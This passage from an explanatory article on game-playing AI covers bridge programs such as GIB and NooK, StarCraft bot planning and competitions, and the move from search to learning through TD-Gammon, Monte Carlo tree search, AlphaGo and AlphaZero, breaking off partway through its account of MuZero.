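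| C | Put off the guess until later | 50 | 25 |
| D | Play in a way that works in both cases | 50 | 50 |

Line C appears to win every time because the solver sees all the cards and always makes the later guess correctly. The program rates C and D as equal and picks between them at random. It makes the contract 75% of the time, even though D would make it every time.

Researchers call this strategy fusion. The solver plays a different card in each possible deal, even though a real declarer cannot tell the deals apart and has to play the same card in all of them. The program also gives no value to playing a card to find out who has the queen, because it evaluates each play as if the queen's location will be known by its next turn.

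Frank and Basin described a second problem, called non-locality. A defender who knows more than declarer can steer the play towards some positions, so reaching a position can be evidence about the hidden cards. A solver that evaluates each position separately misses this evidence.

### Plans that work for many deals

Ginsberg's remedy was to track which deals a line of play would win, as well as how many. He called a set of deals achievable if a single plan wins in all of them. Line D wins all 50 deals in the table. Line C can win the 25 in which West has the queen or the 25 in which East has it, but no single plan wins both sets.

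Calculating every achievable set took too long. GIB needed about a minute for an ending with 32 cards left, and each extra card multiplied the time by about a hundred. The practical version built up one set at a time:

1. It took the first deal in the sample and looked for a plan that would win it.
2. It added the second deal and checked whether one plan could win both. If not, it left the second deal out.
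3. It did the same with each of the remaining deals.

Each check has a yes-or-no answer, so the program could use ordinary fast search. The result depends on the order of the deals. Suppose line D is not available, and West has the queen in one of six sampled deals and East has it in the other five. If the deal with West's queen comes first, the program rejects the other five and ends up with a set of only one deal. GIB then moved the rejected deals forward and tried again, which here would give a set of five. Ginsberg took this reordering method from programs that schedule factory work.

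The new version did far better on problem deals:

| Problems | Number | Bridge Baron 6 | GIB, random dealing only | GIB, achievable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Master level 1 | 36 | 16 | 31 | 36 |
| Level 2 | 36 | 8 | 23 | 34 |
| Level 3 | 36 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Level 4 | 36 | 1 | 21 | 31 |
| Level 5 | 36 | 4 | 13 | 28 |
| 1998 human contest | 12 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| 1990 human contest | 18 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

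The total for Bridge Master rose from 100 to 163. The greatest gain came at level 3, where many problems require declarer to combine several chances, as line D does. The older GIB did better at level 4 than at level 3 because the harder problems more often involve complicated endings, which search handles well. In ordinary play the new version gained only about 0.1 IMPs per deal over the old one, and differences in bidding and defence made that figure uncertain.

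GIB still used plain random dealing when defending. Ginsberg also tried having it consider how the other players would analyse their own possible deals. This took so much computation that GIB had to use smaller samples, and its play became slightly worse.

Cazenave and Ventos's αμ search later addressed the same problem by recording which sampled deals each line of play wins. It does this only for declarer's next few plays, then relies on the double-dummy solver. By 2018 some leading programs were also using single-dummy analysis, which takes account of what a player cannot see. According to the World Computer-Bridge Championship's report on that year's event, Synrey Bridge used it for declarer play, and WBridge5 used it for both declarer play and defence.

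### Bidding by rule and by simulation

GIB's bidding, which Ginsberg considered the weakest part of the program, still depended on about 3,000 hand-written rules. Another bridge program, Q-Plus, had 2,500 rules in 40,000 lines of code. When several bids seemed reasonable, GIB dealt the hidden cards at random, used the rules to predict the rest of the bidding, and solved each resulting contract double dummy.

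This simulation could make a small gap in the rules much more harmful. If the rules recommend a foolish reply to a bid of seven diamonds, the mistake seldom matters to a program that simply follows the rules, because it rarely makes that bid. GIB would bid seven diamonds often, because its simulation predicted that the opponents would reply foolishly, even though real opponents were not following those flawed rules.

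In bidding contests of 20 deals, GIB scored 2 IMPs above the average expert result in 1998 and 9 above it in 2000. The standard deviation over 20 deals is about 25 IMPs, so these margins are weak evidence that GIB bid better than the experts. Ginsberg thought GIB had been lucky that its rules covered most of the problems.

### Learning to bid

Neural networks let programs bid without programmers writing all the rules by hand. *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reported better results than WBridge5's, but on a simplified task where the opponents never bid. *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) covered full bidding. Its network first copied human experts, then improved by playing against itself, and beat WBridge5 by 0.25 IMPs per deal.

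Partners can find it hard to improve their bidding separately, because a new meaning for a bid is useless until both understand it. *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (2020) describes a method for changing both partners' bidding together. But two copies of a program may develop a code that no human partner could follow. To avoid this, *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (2020) started from a million deals that WBridge5 had bid using Standard American Yellow Card, a simple system popular with casual partners online.

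*A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) reports that joint policy search beat WBridge5 by 0.63 IMPs per deal and the human-compatible system beat it by 0.85. The paper's own program won by 1.24 over 1,000 games. If each game was one deal, the standard error would be only about 0.17, so the improvement is real. Its 1.24 lead is close to the 1.5-IMP gap Ginsberg estimated between an average club player and an expert. But all these tests used the same opponent, and a program might beat WBridge5 partly by exploiting its quirks.

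General methods have done much worse. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested search programs developed with the help of language models for many games. Against WBridge5, the versions that used evolved rules of thumb won only 10–16% of deals on average. The best won 37%. Another repeatedly bid up to contracts it could not make and lost more than 5,000 points per deal.

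### NooK and the champions

In March 2022 a program called NooK, from the French company NukkAI, outscored human champions in Paris. *Bridge to Explainable AI* describes the format as 800 deals in 80 sets of ten, with the contract fixed in advance. NooK and the champions played the same deals against the same robot opponents, and NooK scored better in 67 of the sets. NukkAI did not reveal exactly how the program worked. *Bridge to Explainable AI* guesses that people divided the game into types of situation, and that neural networks then learned to copy a double-dummy solver without seeing the hidden cards.

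Noam Brown, who had helped build poker programs that beat top professionals, objected that NooK had not beaten champions at bridge. His reasons, quoted in Fortune (2022), were that NooK did not bid, which he considered the hardest part of the game, and did not play with people, who adapt in ways that a fixed robot does not. He concluded that bridge "remains an unsolved challenge for A.I."

A later robot tournament gives the second objection some support. *Josh Rosenbluth Wins the Spring 2026 NABC Robot Individual* (Jessy, 2026) reports that Rosenbluth, who finished first among 2,066 players in February 2026, said playing against robots required its own strategies. After learning them, he could compete with world-class players who were far better than him at ordinary bridge. A high score against fixed robots therefore partly measures how well a player has adapted to them. NooK's result is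 strong evidence about its declarer play in that setting, but weaker evidence of how it would do against champions at the table.

### Programs and experts today

Chip Martel, a world champion and computer scientist, predicted in 1997 that GIB would be the best bridge player in the world by about 2003. In 2001 Ginsberg thought the work was roughly on schedule. But GIB never won another computer championship, and the programs Jack and WBridge5 won 16 of the 20 titles from 2000 to 2019. *Optimizing αμ* still rated the best programs far below professionals and closer to good amateurs, and blamed this partly on strategy fusion and non-locality.

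More recent comparisons come from Bridge Base Online (BBO), a bridge website that uses GIB as its standard robot. BBO sometimes has its robots replay tournaments in which people had robot partners and opponents. In November 2024 it compared GIB with Ben, a program that learned from hundreds of millions of deals played by people. According to BBO (2024), Ben's card play does not use double-dummy analysis. BBO's *GIB vs Ben vs Humans* gives the results, including those of an improved version called Big Ben:

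| Robot | Stars & Platinum (no bidding) | Zenith (with bidding) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced GIB | 56.58%, 57th of 644 | 54.22%, 541st of 1,783 |
| Big Ben | 53.26%, 165th | 55.83%, 407th |
| Ben | 50.00%, 313th | 51.00%, 852nd |

An average score is 50%. BBO's *AI Evolution in the World of Bridge* describes the Stars & Platinum event as one for star players and others with good results in top-level tournaments. Advanced GIB's score put it in the top 9% of this field. Its rank may understate its ability, because the robots' scores were averages over many attempts, while some of the people above it probably had a lucky tournament.

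The results change when bidding matters. In *GIB vs Ben vs Humans*, lorserker (2024), a BBO staff member, wrote that GIB's strength is declarer play and its weakness is bidding, especially when both sides compete for the contract, as they often do in the Zenith event. In January 2025, another staff member wrote in the same discussion that nobody had changed GIB's main bidding rules in years. One user reported that a pair of GIBs at a club in Italy, where people bid differently, first scored 58% but later fell to 45% or slightly less.

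## How do programs plan in real-time strategy games?

In a real-time strategy (RTS) game, a player gives orders to dozens of units at once while the opponent does the same, whereas a bridge player chooses from at most 13 cards while the other players wait. Before large-scale learning, no single method could play an RTS game well, so programmers divided the game into smaller problems and used search, planning or fixed rules for each.

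Most of this research used *StarCraft: Brood War*, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998. Each player starts with a few workers on a large map and sends them to gather minerals and gas. The player spends these on more workers, buildings, research and soldiers, and wins by destroying the opponent's buildings. Players choose from three races: the Protoss have strong but expensive units, the Zerg have cheap ones in large numbers, and the Terrans fall in between. A player can rush by putting everything into an early attack. A rush easily beats an opponent who has neglected defence, but if it fails, the attacker has a weaker economy for the rest of the game.

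### What breaks ordinary search

*Experiments with Game Tree Search in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Ontañón, 2012) developed a real-time version of minimax because RTS games have no turns. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2013) listed further obstacles. Actions take time to complete, and some succeed only by chance. Players see only the areas near their own units, a restriction known as the fog of war. StarCraft also advances 24 times a second, or about once every 42 milliseconds.

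The survey estimated the number of possible positions in StarCraft from a map of 128 × 128 squares with 400 units on it. Each unit can stand on any of the 16,384 squares, which gives 16,384⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁸⁵, arrangements. This counts only where the units are, not their health or what they are doing. The survey's figures for other games are about 10⁵⁰ positions for chess and about 10¹⁷⁰ for Go.

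The survey estimated the branching factor by assuming that each unit has about ten sensible actions at any moment. A player with 50 to 200 units can therefore choose from 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ combinations of actions. A 25-minute game lasts 36,000 frames, while a chess game lasts about 80 plies.

A player makes fewer real decisions than these numbers suggest, because most units continue what they were doing from one frame to the next. But even if each of 50 units could only attack or retreat, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations at a single moment. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering would only halve the exponent.

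### Buro's call for research

In 2003 Michael Buro, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, presented a short paper urging AI researchers to work on real-time strategy (RTS) games. The full version, Buro and Furtak's *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research*, gave three reasons why commercial programs played so badly. The games were fast, with many objects and hidden information. Companies gave AI only about 15% of the processor time and memory because graphics sold more games. Programmers also had no competitions like the ones that had driven progress in chess.

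Buro and Furtak wanted researchers to work on planning against an opponent in real time, acting on incomplete information, learning an opponent's habits, reasoning about space and time, managing resources, cooperating with allies and finding paths. They illustrated the planning problem with a *Warcraft II* map in which trees sealed off each player's corner and a gold mine lay in the centre. People soon realised they should cut through the trees at once and claim the mine. The computer player started cutting only after its own gold ran out, and it lost. Cutting down a tree brings no immediate benefit, so a program has to connect it with a goal that is minutes away.

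Game companies did not provide a way to connect outside programs, so Buro's group began building a free RTS game called ORTS in 2001. They thought there was a good chance of creating a strong program "within a couple of years". Researchers held ORTS competitions from 2006 to 2009, then moved to StarCraft once the BWAPI programming interface let them connect their own programs, or bots. Nine years after the original call, Buro and Churchill (2012) reported in *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions* that people still beat the programs through long-range planning and better reasoning about space and time.

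### Dividing the game into levels

Most StarCraft bots divided the game roughly as follows:

| Level | What it decides | Common methods |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Whether to rush, defend or expand, and which army to build | Fixed scripts, finite-state machines, plans taken from recorded games |
| Economy | What to produce next, and which workers gather what | Fixed build orders, build-order search |
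| Tactics | Where groups of units go and when they attack | Terrain analysis, hand-written rules, sampling |
| Unit control | Which enemy each unit shoots and when it retreats | Scripts, potential fields, alpha-beta in small battles |

Ontañón and colleagues estimated that a strategy typically lasts about three minutes, a tactical decision 30 seconds and an order to a single unit one second. Each level limits the choices at the level below. For example, a player might choose to rush, then decide to surround the enemy, and then have each unit kite, which means shooting, stepping back while its weapon reloads and shooting again.

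A finite-state machine is a set of behaviours, such as "gathering" and "attacking", with conditions for switching between them. Programmers can write and test one easily, but opponents soon learn what triggers each switch. Potential fields give every point on the map a value, high near a target and low near danger, and each unit moves to the best neighbouring point. This takes very little computation, but a unit can get stuck behind an obstacle because the method doesn't look ahead.

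For tactics, most bots used a program that divided the map into regions and found the narrow passages between them. Some researchers tried Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations of the game and grows a game tree towards moves that have done well in them. *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI* (Robertson and Watson, 2014) describes a 2009 experiment in which Balla and Fern used this method to move groups of foot soldiers in *Wargus*, an open-source version of *Warcraft II*. Their program won every scenario, which none of the scripted players did. It controlled only whole groups of one kind of unit on an empty map, and the game's built-in AI handled the fighting.

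Dividing the game among separate parts of a bot creates conflicts between them. The part that constructs buildings and the part that trains soldiers may both need the same minerals. The bot BTHAI gave them to whichever part requested them first, while AIUR used a single spending manager to decide what the other parts could buy. In BroodwarBotQ, the parts bid against each other for control of units. *Incorporating Search Algorithms into RTS Game Agents* (Churchill and Buro, 2012) treated joining the parts into a working player as a separate research problem.

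### Searching for a build order

A build order is the sequence in which a player produces buildings and units, usually at the start of the game. Strong players study build orders much as chess players study openings. *Build Order Optimization in StarCraft* (Churchill and Buro, 2011) describes a program that works out build orders during play. Given a list of things to produce, the program looks for the sequence that would finish soonest. It ignores the opponent, which is reasonable in the opening because the two sides seldom meet.

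The program needed data on what each action requires, occupies and uses up. To train a Dragoon, a Protoss unit that shoots from a distance, a player must already have a building called a Cybernetics Core. Training the Dragoon occupies another building, a Gateway, for 600 frames and uses up 125 minerals and 50 gas. Churchill and Buro estimated from professional games that each worker gathers 0.045 minerals or 0.07 gas per frame.

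Suppose a player wants four Dragoons and has both required buildings, eight workers mining minerals, three gathering gas and no saved resources. The eight miners bring in 0.36 minerals per frame, so the player can start the first Dragoon after 125 / 0.36 ≈ 347 frames. The player could also buy a second Gateway. Assume it costs 150 minerals and takes 900 frames to build, plus the 96 frames the program allows for a worker to reach the site.

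| Action | Start frame with one Gateway | Start frame with a second Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| First Dragoon | 347 | 347 |
| Pay for second Gateway | – | 764 (ready at 1,760) |
| Second Dragoon | 947 | 1,111 |
| Third Dragoon | 1,547 | 1,711 |
| Fourth Dragoon | 2,147 | 1,806 |
| **All four finished** | **2,747** | **2,406** |

The second Gateway delays two of the Dragoons by 164 frames each, but the player has all four Dragoons 341 frames (14 seconds) sooner. The last Dragoon finishes at frame 2,564 if the player buys the Gateway before the first Dragoon, and at frame 2,707 if the player waits until after the second. A full search would also consider training more workers.

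Churchill and Buro's program used a method called branch and bound. It started with any plan that reached the goal, then looked for faster ones. It abandoned a partial plan if, even by an optimistic estimate, the plan would finish no sooner than the best one found so far. In the example, once the program has found the 2,406-frame plan, it can reject any plan that still has a Dragoon to start at frame 1,900, because that Dragoon cannot be finished before frame 2,500.

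The program also skipped waiting time by choosing the next item and jumping ahead to the first frame on which the player could start it. The search for four Dragoons and a Gateway therefore involved five decisions in a row instead of one for each of 2,406 frames. A faster version could produce several units of the same kind as a single step, as professionals often do.

Churchill and Buro compared the program with 520 build orders from 100 recorded games by professionals and other high-level tournament players. The program's goals were to produce whatever the human player had produced over each two-minute stretch. For build orders shorter than 250 seconds, the program's plans were at least as fast as the human's in about 90% of cases. For those between 250 and 500 seconds, 90% of its plans took no more than 9% longer than the human's. The faster version did about as well, and its computing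 time for these longer build orders was usually less than a tenth of the plan's duration.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human players, who may have changed their minds partway through, whereas the program knew the final goal from the start. It also tested only how quickly the program could carry out a strategy, and people still had to choose the goals. Stanley and Churchill's later paper, *Search Ordering for StarCraft Build Order Optimization*, still described finding the best build order for an arbitrary goal as an open problem.

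### Alpha-beta for a battle

Battles are easier to search than whole games because they involve fewer units and end sooner. Churchill, Saffidine and Buro (2012), in *Fast Heuristic Search for RTS Game Combat Scenarios*, adapted alpha-beta for small ones, in a simplified simulator without hidden areas or collisions. They had to make three changes:

1. Actions take time, so the program jumps to the next moment when any unit can move or shoot.
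2. If both sides can act at that moment, the program has one choose first and the other second, but carries out both choices together. Otherwise, when two nearly dead units faced each other, whichever side chose first would kill the other's unit before it could shoot back.
3. When the program reaches its depth limit, it finishes the battle with both sides following a fixed script and uses the result as the score.

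The side that chooses second has an advantage because it can respond to the first side's choice. The program reduced this advantage by alternating which side chose first, but could not remove it completely because in some battles, as in rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose at random.

The scripted ending was compared with two formulas. The simpler one multiplies each unit's remaining health by the damage it does per frame and adds the results. It scores one unit with 100 health the same as two similar units with 50 each, even though the pair does twice as much damage until one of them dies. The second formula uses the square root of health, which gives the pair 2√50 ≈ 14.1 and the single unit √100 = 10.

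They tested the program against seven scripts in battles of two to eight units per side, with five milliseconds for each decision. A draw counted as half a win:

| How the program scored unfinished battles | Average score against all scripts | Score against the strongest script |
|---|---|---|
| Health × damage | 59% | 32% |
| √Health × damage | 80% | 64% |
| Scripted ending | 92% | 87% |

The strongest script avoided wasting shots on enemies that other units were already about to kill. The program used this same script to finish battles, but by searching first, it beat the script alone 87% of the time. When the program knew in advance which script its opponent was following, it scored at least 95% against every script.

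Robertson and Watson report that in StarCraft itself, the program won 84% of its battles against the built-in AI, although the simulator had predicted 100%. It did worst when it needed hit-and-run attacks, probably because the simulator left out collisions and acceleration. It also could not handle more than eight units per side in the time available. If each unit has five possible actions, there are 390,625 combinations for eight units and about 10³⁵ for 50.

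### Choosing scripts instead of moves

For larger battles, Churchill and Buro (2013), in *Portfolio Greedy Search and Simulation for Large-Scale Combat in StarCraft*, searched over scripts instead of individual actions. They gave the program a portfolio of two scripts, the one that avoids wasted shots and one for kiting. It then decided which script each unit should follow:

1. It gives every unit the same script, simulates the battle, and repeats this with the other script. It keeps whichever does better.
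2. It takes the first unit and tries both scripts for it while the others keep theirs, again keeping the better one.
3. It does the same for each remaining unit.
4. Each unit carries out the action that its script recommends at that moment.

With 50 units, steps 2 and 3 take 100 simulated battles, whereas trying every way to assign one of two scripts to each unit would take about 10¹⁵. Because the program changes one unit's script at a time, it can miss an improvement that requires changing two units' scripts together.

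Portfolio search played 500 battles at each size against alpha-beta and the same number against a version of Monte Carlo tree search, with 40 milliseconds per decision. When the armies started apart, as they usually do in a real game, it achieved these scores:

| Units per side | Against alpha-beta | Against Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32% | 51% |
| 16 | 85% | 73% |
| 32 | 95% | 89% |
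| 50 | 99% | 92% |

Alpha-beta did better than portfolio search in small battles, where it could examine a useful share of the possible actions. In larger ones, both rival methods considered only 20 combinations of actions in each position, because without that limit they often failed to look beyond the first move. When the armies started mixed together, portfolio search scored only 41–54%, because most units were already within range of an enemy and clever movement could gain little.

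A program can also choose one script for its whole side. *Search in Real-Time Video Games* (Cowling, Buro and colleagues) describes RTSplan, which did this in a simplified game about attacking and defending bases. It simulated every pairing of its scripts with the opponent's and put the results in a table. Any fixed choice is easy to counter if script A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so RTSplan calculated how often to use each script and picked one at random in those proportions. RTSplan beat every individual script in its collection.

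### Plans from recorded games

Build-order and combat search leave the overall strategy to people. Case-based planning takes strategies from recorded games. In 2007 a team led by Santiago Ontañón built a case-based planner for *Wargus*, as part of work that included a system called Darmok. According to Robertson and Watson, a person played the game and then labelled the recording with the goal behind each group of actions. The program stored each goal, along with the situation and the actions, as a "case". During a new game, it looked for cases with the right goal and a similar situation, adapted them and joined them into a plan for winning. It could change any part of the plan that failed.

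Cadena and Garrido used the same general approach in 2011 to build a StarCraft player from a single recorded game. The program stored exact numbers of buildings and units for strategic decisions but used vague descriptions such as "few" and "many" for tactical ones, so that more situations would match. It won about 60% of its games against StarCraft's built-in AI and tied about 15%. These games used the same map and opponent as the recording, so the result does not show how well the program's plans would work in other conditions.

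Case-based planners often either failed to detect a change in the overall situation until an individual action failed, or discarded a whole plan because one action failed. Goal-driven autonomy is designed to prevent this by recording what each plan should achieve. Suppose a bot's plan assumes it will face only ground troops, but the bot then detects aircraft. It records the difference, searches for an explanation (perhaps the enemy has built an airbase), and adds a new goal of building air defences.

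Ben Weber, Michael Mateas and Arnav Jhala used this method in a bot called EISBot. In the 2011 competition at AIIDE, a conference on AI in digital entertainment, EISBot won 60.6% of its games against other bots and finished fifth. It also played people on a competitive online ladder and ranked above 48% of them. At first, its developers had to enter all its goals and expectations by hand, but it later learned some of them from demonstrations.

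### HTN planning with an opponent

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, Bridge Baron's method, suits RTS games because strategies naturally divide into goals and subgoals. In 2008 Jasper Laagland wrote an HTN planner for *Spring*, an open-source RTS game. The planner usually beat the game's built-in AI when it used a balanced strategy. Robertson and Watson attribute this mainly to better use of resources. The planner could react to setbacks, for example by replacing a destroyed building, but it did not search through the enemy's possible plans.

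*Adversarial Hierarchical-Task Network Planning for Complex Real-Time Games* (Ontañón and Buro, 2015) combines HTN planning with minimax. Both sides have tasks and methods for breaking them down, and each branch of the game tree is a choice of method rather than an individual action. Suppose one side can attack with light or heavy units and the other can defend or counterattack. The planner works out the four combinations in more detail, simulates what happens and chooses the method with the best result against the enemy's strongest reply. Bridge Baron's planner averaged over the defenders' replies instead.

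Ontañón and Buro extended the method to actions that take time or happen simultaneously, and it became a standard planner for microRTS, a small game designed for research. *Modified Adversarial Hierarchical Task Network Planning in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Sun, Jiao and colleagues, 2017) described two versions. Both had 12 basic actions, but one had nine methods for three kinds of task and the other had 49 methods for nine kinds.

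Sun and colleagues identified two weaknesses in the planner. First, it could not represent a task that was useful but not essential. For example, luring the enemy out of a fort makes an attack easier, but the attack can go ahead even if the lure fails. Second, when a task failed, the planner dropped it and continued with the rest of the plan, even if the remaining actions no longer had any purpose. Their version cancelled the affected tasks and switched to the best alternative it had saved.

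They tested it against the original planner, a random player, two scripted rushes and Monte Carlo tree search, with 20 to 200 milliseconds per frame. The largest map had 16 × 16 squares, one sixty-fourth the area of the StarCraft map in the earlier estimate, so the experiments don't show that the method could play a full game of StarCraft.

### StarCraft competitions

The first AIIDE competition, in 2010, attracted 26 entries. A team from the University of California, Berkeley won the full-game event with Overmind. The program built fast flying units called mutalisks, which can attack while moving, and steered them with potential fields. Other programmers soon realised that an early rush could beat Overmind, and the team did not enter it the next year.

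Three other bots led the next competitions. CIG was a similar event at a conference on computational intelligence in games:

| Bot | AIIDE 2011 wins | AIIDE 2012 wins | CIG 2012 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | 88.9% | 84.4% | 78.3% |
| UAlbertaBot | 79.4% | 68.6% | 65.2% |
| AIUR | 70.3% | 72.2% | 60.4% |

Skynet followed one of a few prepared strategies and controlled its units well in battle. UAlbertaBot, by Churchill and Buro, attacked early with Protoss soldiers and used build-order search to produce them quickly. AIUR picked a "mood" at random, such as aggressive or defensive, which affected its build order and its attacks.

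In 2011 Skynet won 26 of its 30 games against UAlbertaBot, UAlbertaBot won 29 of 30 against AIUR, and AIUR won 19 of 30 against Skynet. Ontañón and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors. The first two results are clear, but AIUR's advantage over Skynet is less certain, because a bot would win at least 19 of 30 games against an equally strong opponent about 10% of the time.

From 2012, the AIIDE competition let bots save information between games. AIUR and UAlbertaBot used this to favour strategies that had worked against the same opponent, choosing from a list their programmers had written.

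### Against skilled people

After the 2011 competition, Skynet played Oriol Vinyals, a former professional who had not competed for several years. Vinyals won 2–0. In the first game, Skynet nearly beat him with an early rush, but then sent its soldiers in one at a time, which gave him time to recover. In the second, Skynet kept shooting at medics after they had no soldiers left to heal, while Vinyals's tanks destroyed its army. Vinyals later worked on AlphaStar, the learning program that reached the top level of *StarCraft II*.

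In 2012 Skynet lost both its games to Mike Lange, known as Bakuryu, one of the best Zerg players outside Korea. In the first game, he ran a few cheap units around inside the program's base. Skynet's soldiers and half its workers chased them without success while he built up his economy. A person would have realised the raid was a delaying tactic and left most of the workers to keep mining.

According to Ontañón and colleagues, the best bots on the online ladder ranked between D and D+, average amateurs between C+ and B, and professionals between A− and A+. These ranks seem to conflict with EISBot's finish above 48% of players, but they could both be true if many players on the ladder had low ranks.

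### Why scripts often beat planners

Strategies written by people performed well mainly because the other bots could not adapt to them. Ontañón and colleagues compared the openings bots used against different opponents in 2011 and 2012. Skynet used the same opening against everyone except Terran players. On a website where bots played each other continuously, two new bots, KillerBot and Ximp, rose to the top in turn, each with a fixed strategy that the others could not counter. A person would probably have found a counter after a few games.

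Such a strategy can be very narrow. Xelnaga, a modified version of AIUR, tried to get invisible soldiers into the enemy's base early to attack its workers. It won about 70% of its games against Skynet on three-player maps, but consistently lost to AIUR itself.

Scripts also avoid much of the work planners do. A planner needs an accurate model of the game, a guess about what the enemy is doing out of sight and enough time to compare alternatives. A good script already contains decisions that people have tested in many games. Search did well on parts of the game that programmers could model accurately, such as UAlbertaBot's build orders, but nobody had a planner that could connect those parts quickly enough to run the whole game. For example, some bots could drop soldiers behind enemy lines from a transport, but only if a programmer had written that manoeuvre in advance.

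Reliability mattered too, and a simple bot that worked could do better than a more ambitious one. In the first round of the 2011 CIG competition, Xelnaga crashed in 12 of its 40 games and another bot crashed in 17, and each crash counted as a loss. Every bot in the 2012 competition sometimes failed to finish off an opponent it had already beaten.

### Planners in commercial games

Planning had more commercial success in shooters, where each computer-controlled character needs only a short plan. For *F.E.A.R.* (2005), Jeff Orkin used goal-oriented action planning, in which a character combines actions such as moving and attacking to reach a goal. Robertson and Watson cite the game developer Alex Champandard's view that this method became a dead end as developers moved to hierarchical planners, which were faster and easier to maintain. *Killzone 2* used a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner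 that planned as if the world would not change and replanned whenever it did. In *Advanced Real-Time Hierarchical Task Network* (2021), a paper from the game company Square Enix, Namiki, Mori and colleagues said that HTN planning was widespread in the industry but that replanning was its basic problem in real-time games.

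## What became of search and planning once programs learned to play?

Samuel's checkers program learned the weights of its evaluation function, but people supplied the features. From the 1990s, programs learned the whole evaluation function, then which moves to search, and eventually the model of the game used in the search. The strongest chess programs still search, but AlphaStar, which reached the top level of *StarCraft II* in 2019, used no explicit search.

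### TD-Gammon

Backgammon's dice produce so many branches that a program can't look far ahead, so it depends heavily on its evaluation function. In 1980 Hans Berliner's program BKG, which used a hand-tuned function, beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1. Berliner's analysis showed that Villa had been the better player. He thought a good intermediate player would win such a short match about a third of the time.

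Gerald Tesauro of IBM instead used a neural network in TD-Gammon. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of adjustable weights, so it can represent features that matter only in combination. TD-Gammon's network estimated each side's chances of winning. If it gives a player a 60% chance and, one turn later, 70%, temporal-difference learning adjusts the weights to move the first estimate towards 70%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the later estimate. A setting called λ (lambda) controls how strongly each correction also affects the estimates for earlier positions.

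The program trained by playing itself, without expert games or an opening library. Allen (2018) reports in *Mastering Games with AI* that a version given only the raw board could compete with earlier programs. The version that played people also had some features chosen by experts, and it lost a 40-game match to a former world champion, Bill Robertie, by one point. It looked only two moves ahead, so experts were better at tactics, but it often judged positions better than they did. Professionals changed how they played some positions after long series of simulated games confirmed the program's choices.

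### Choosing what to search by sampling

Go needs deeper search than backgammon, and nobody had written a good evaluation function for it. In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search in a Go program, Crazy Stone. The method repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. Starting from the present position, it follows the stored tree, using a formula to choose each move.
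2. When it leaves the stored tree, it adds the new position.
3. It plays the rest of the game with random or nearly random moves.
4. It records the result in every stored position along the way.

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the standard selection formula the same year. The program chooses the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the move, w is the number of those tries that it won, N is the number of tries for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for moves with few tries. Here is the choice after 100 tries, with c = 0.5:

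| Move | Tries | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 |

The program tries C next. C has won less often than A, but ten tries are too few to dismiss it. If C loses twice in a row, its total falls to 0.73 and the program returns to A. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

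This is a selective search, like Shannon's type B, but it selects moves by their results so far instead of by a fixed rule. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls how strange this seemed to researchers trained in minimax and full-width search, because the new method deliberately left moves out and still played Go much better than minimax. Even so, the best Go programs remained at amateur level for almost another ten years.

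### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks in AlphaGo. A policy network gave each legal move a probability. It first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved through self-play. A value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, which made the program less dependent on random games. The selection formula became, in simplified form,

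Q + cP√N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value the search has found for the move and P is its probability according to the policy network. With N = 100 and c = 1, an untried move with a probability of 0.3 gets a bonus of 3, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.01. The search will probably not reach the second move for a long time.

The policy network therefore did the job of Shannon's function h, and it could make the same kind of mistake. In the fourth game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had given a probability of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly and lost, its only defeat in the match.

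| Year | Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European Go champion | 5–0 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie, world Go champion | 3–0 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | The AlphaGo that beat Lee | 100–0 |
| 2018 | AlphaZero | Stockfish 8, at chess | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and AlphaZero used the same approach for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Each program plays itself, running a tree search before every move. The policy network then learns to predict how the search divided its tries among the moves, and the value network learns to predict the result of the game. The improved networks strengthen the next search, which produces better training data.

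AlphaZero's first chess match, 100 games in 2017, drew complaints that Stockfish had too little memory and an unusual fixed time of one minute per move. In the 2018 match, which used a normal time limit, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero scored 57%, equivalent to a lead of about 50 rating points. It ran on Google's specialised processors, so it is hard to say how much of that lead came from its method rather than its hardware.

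### Searching inside a learned model

To search, AlphaZero needed the rules of the game, which determine the position each move leads to. Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind removed this requirement in MuZero, which they described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero has three learned parts:

- One converts the present position into a list of numbers.
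- Another takes such a list and a possible move, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward.
- The last estimates from a list how good the situation is and which moves look promising.

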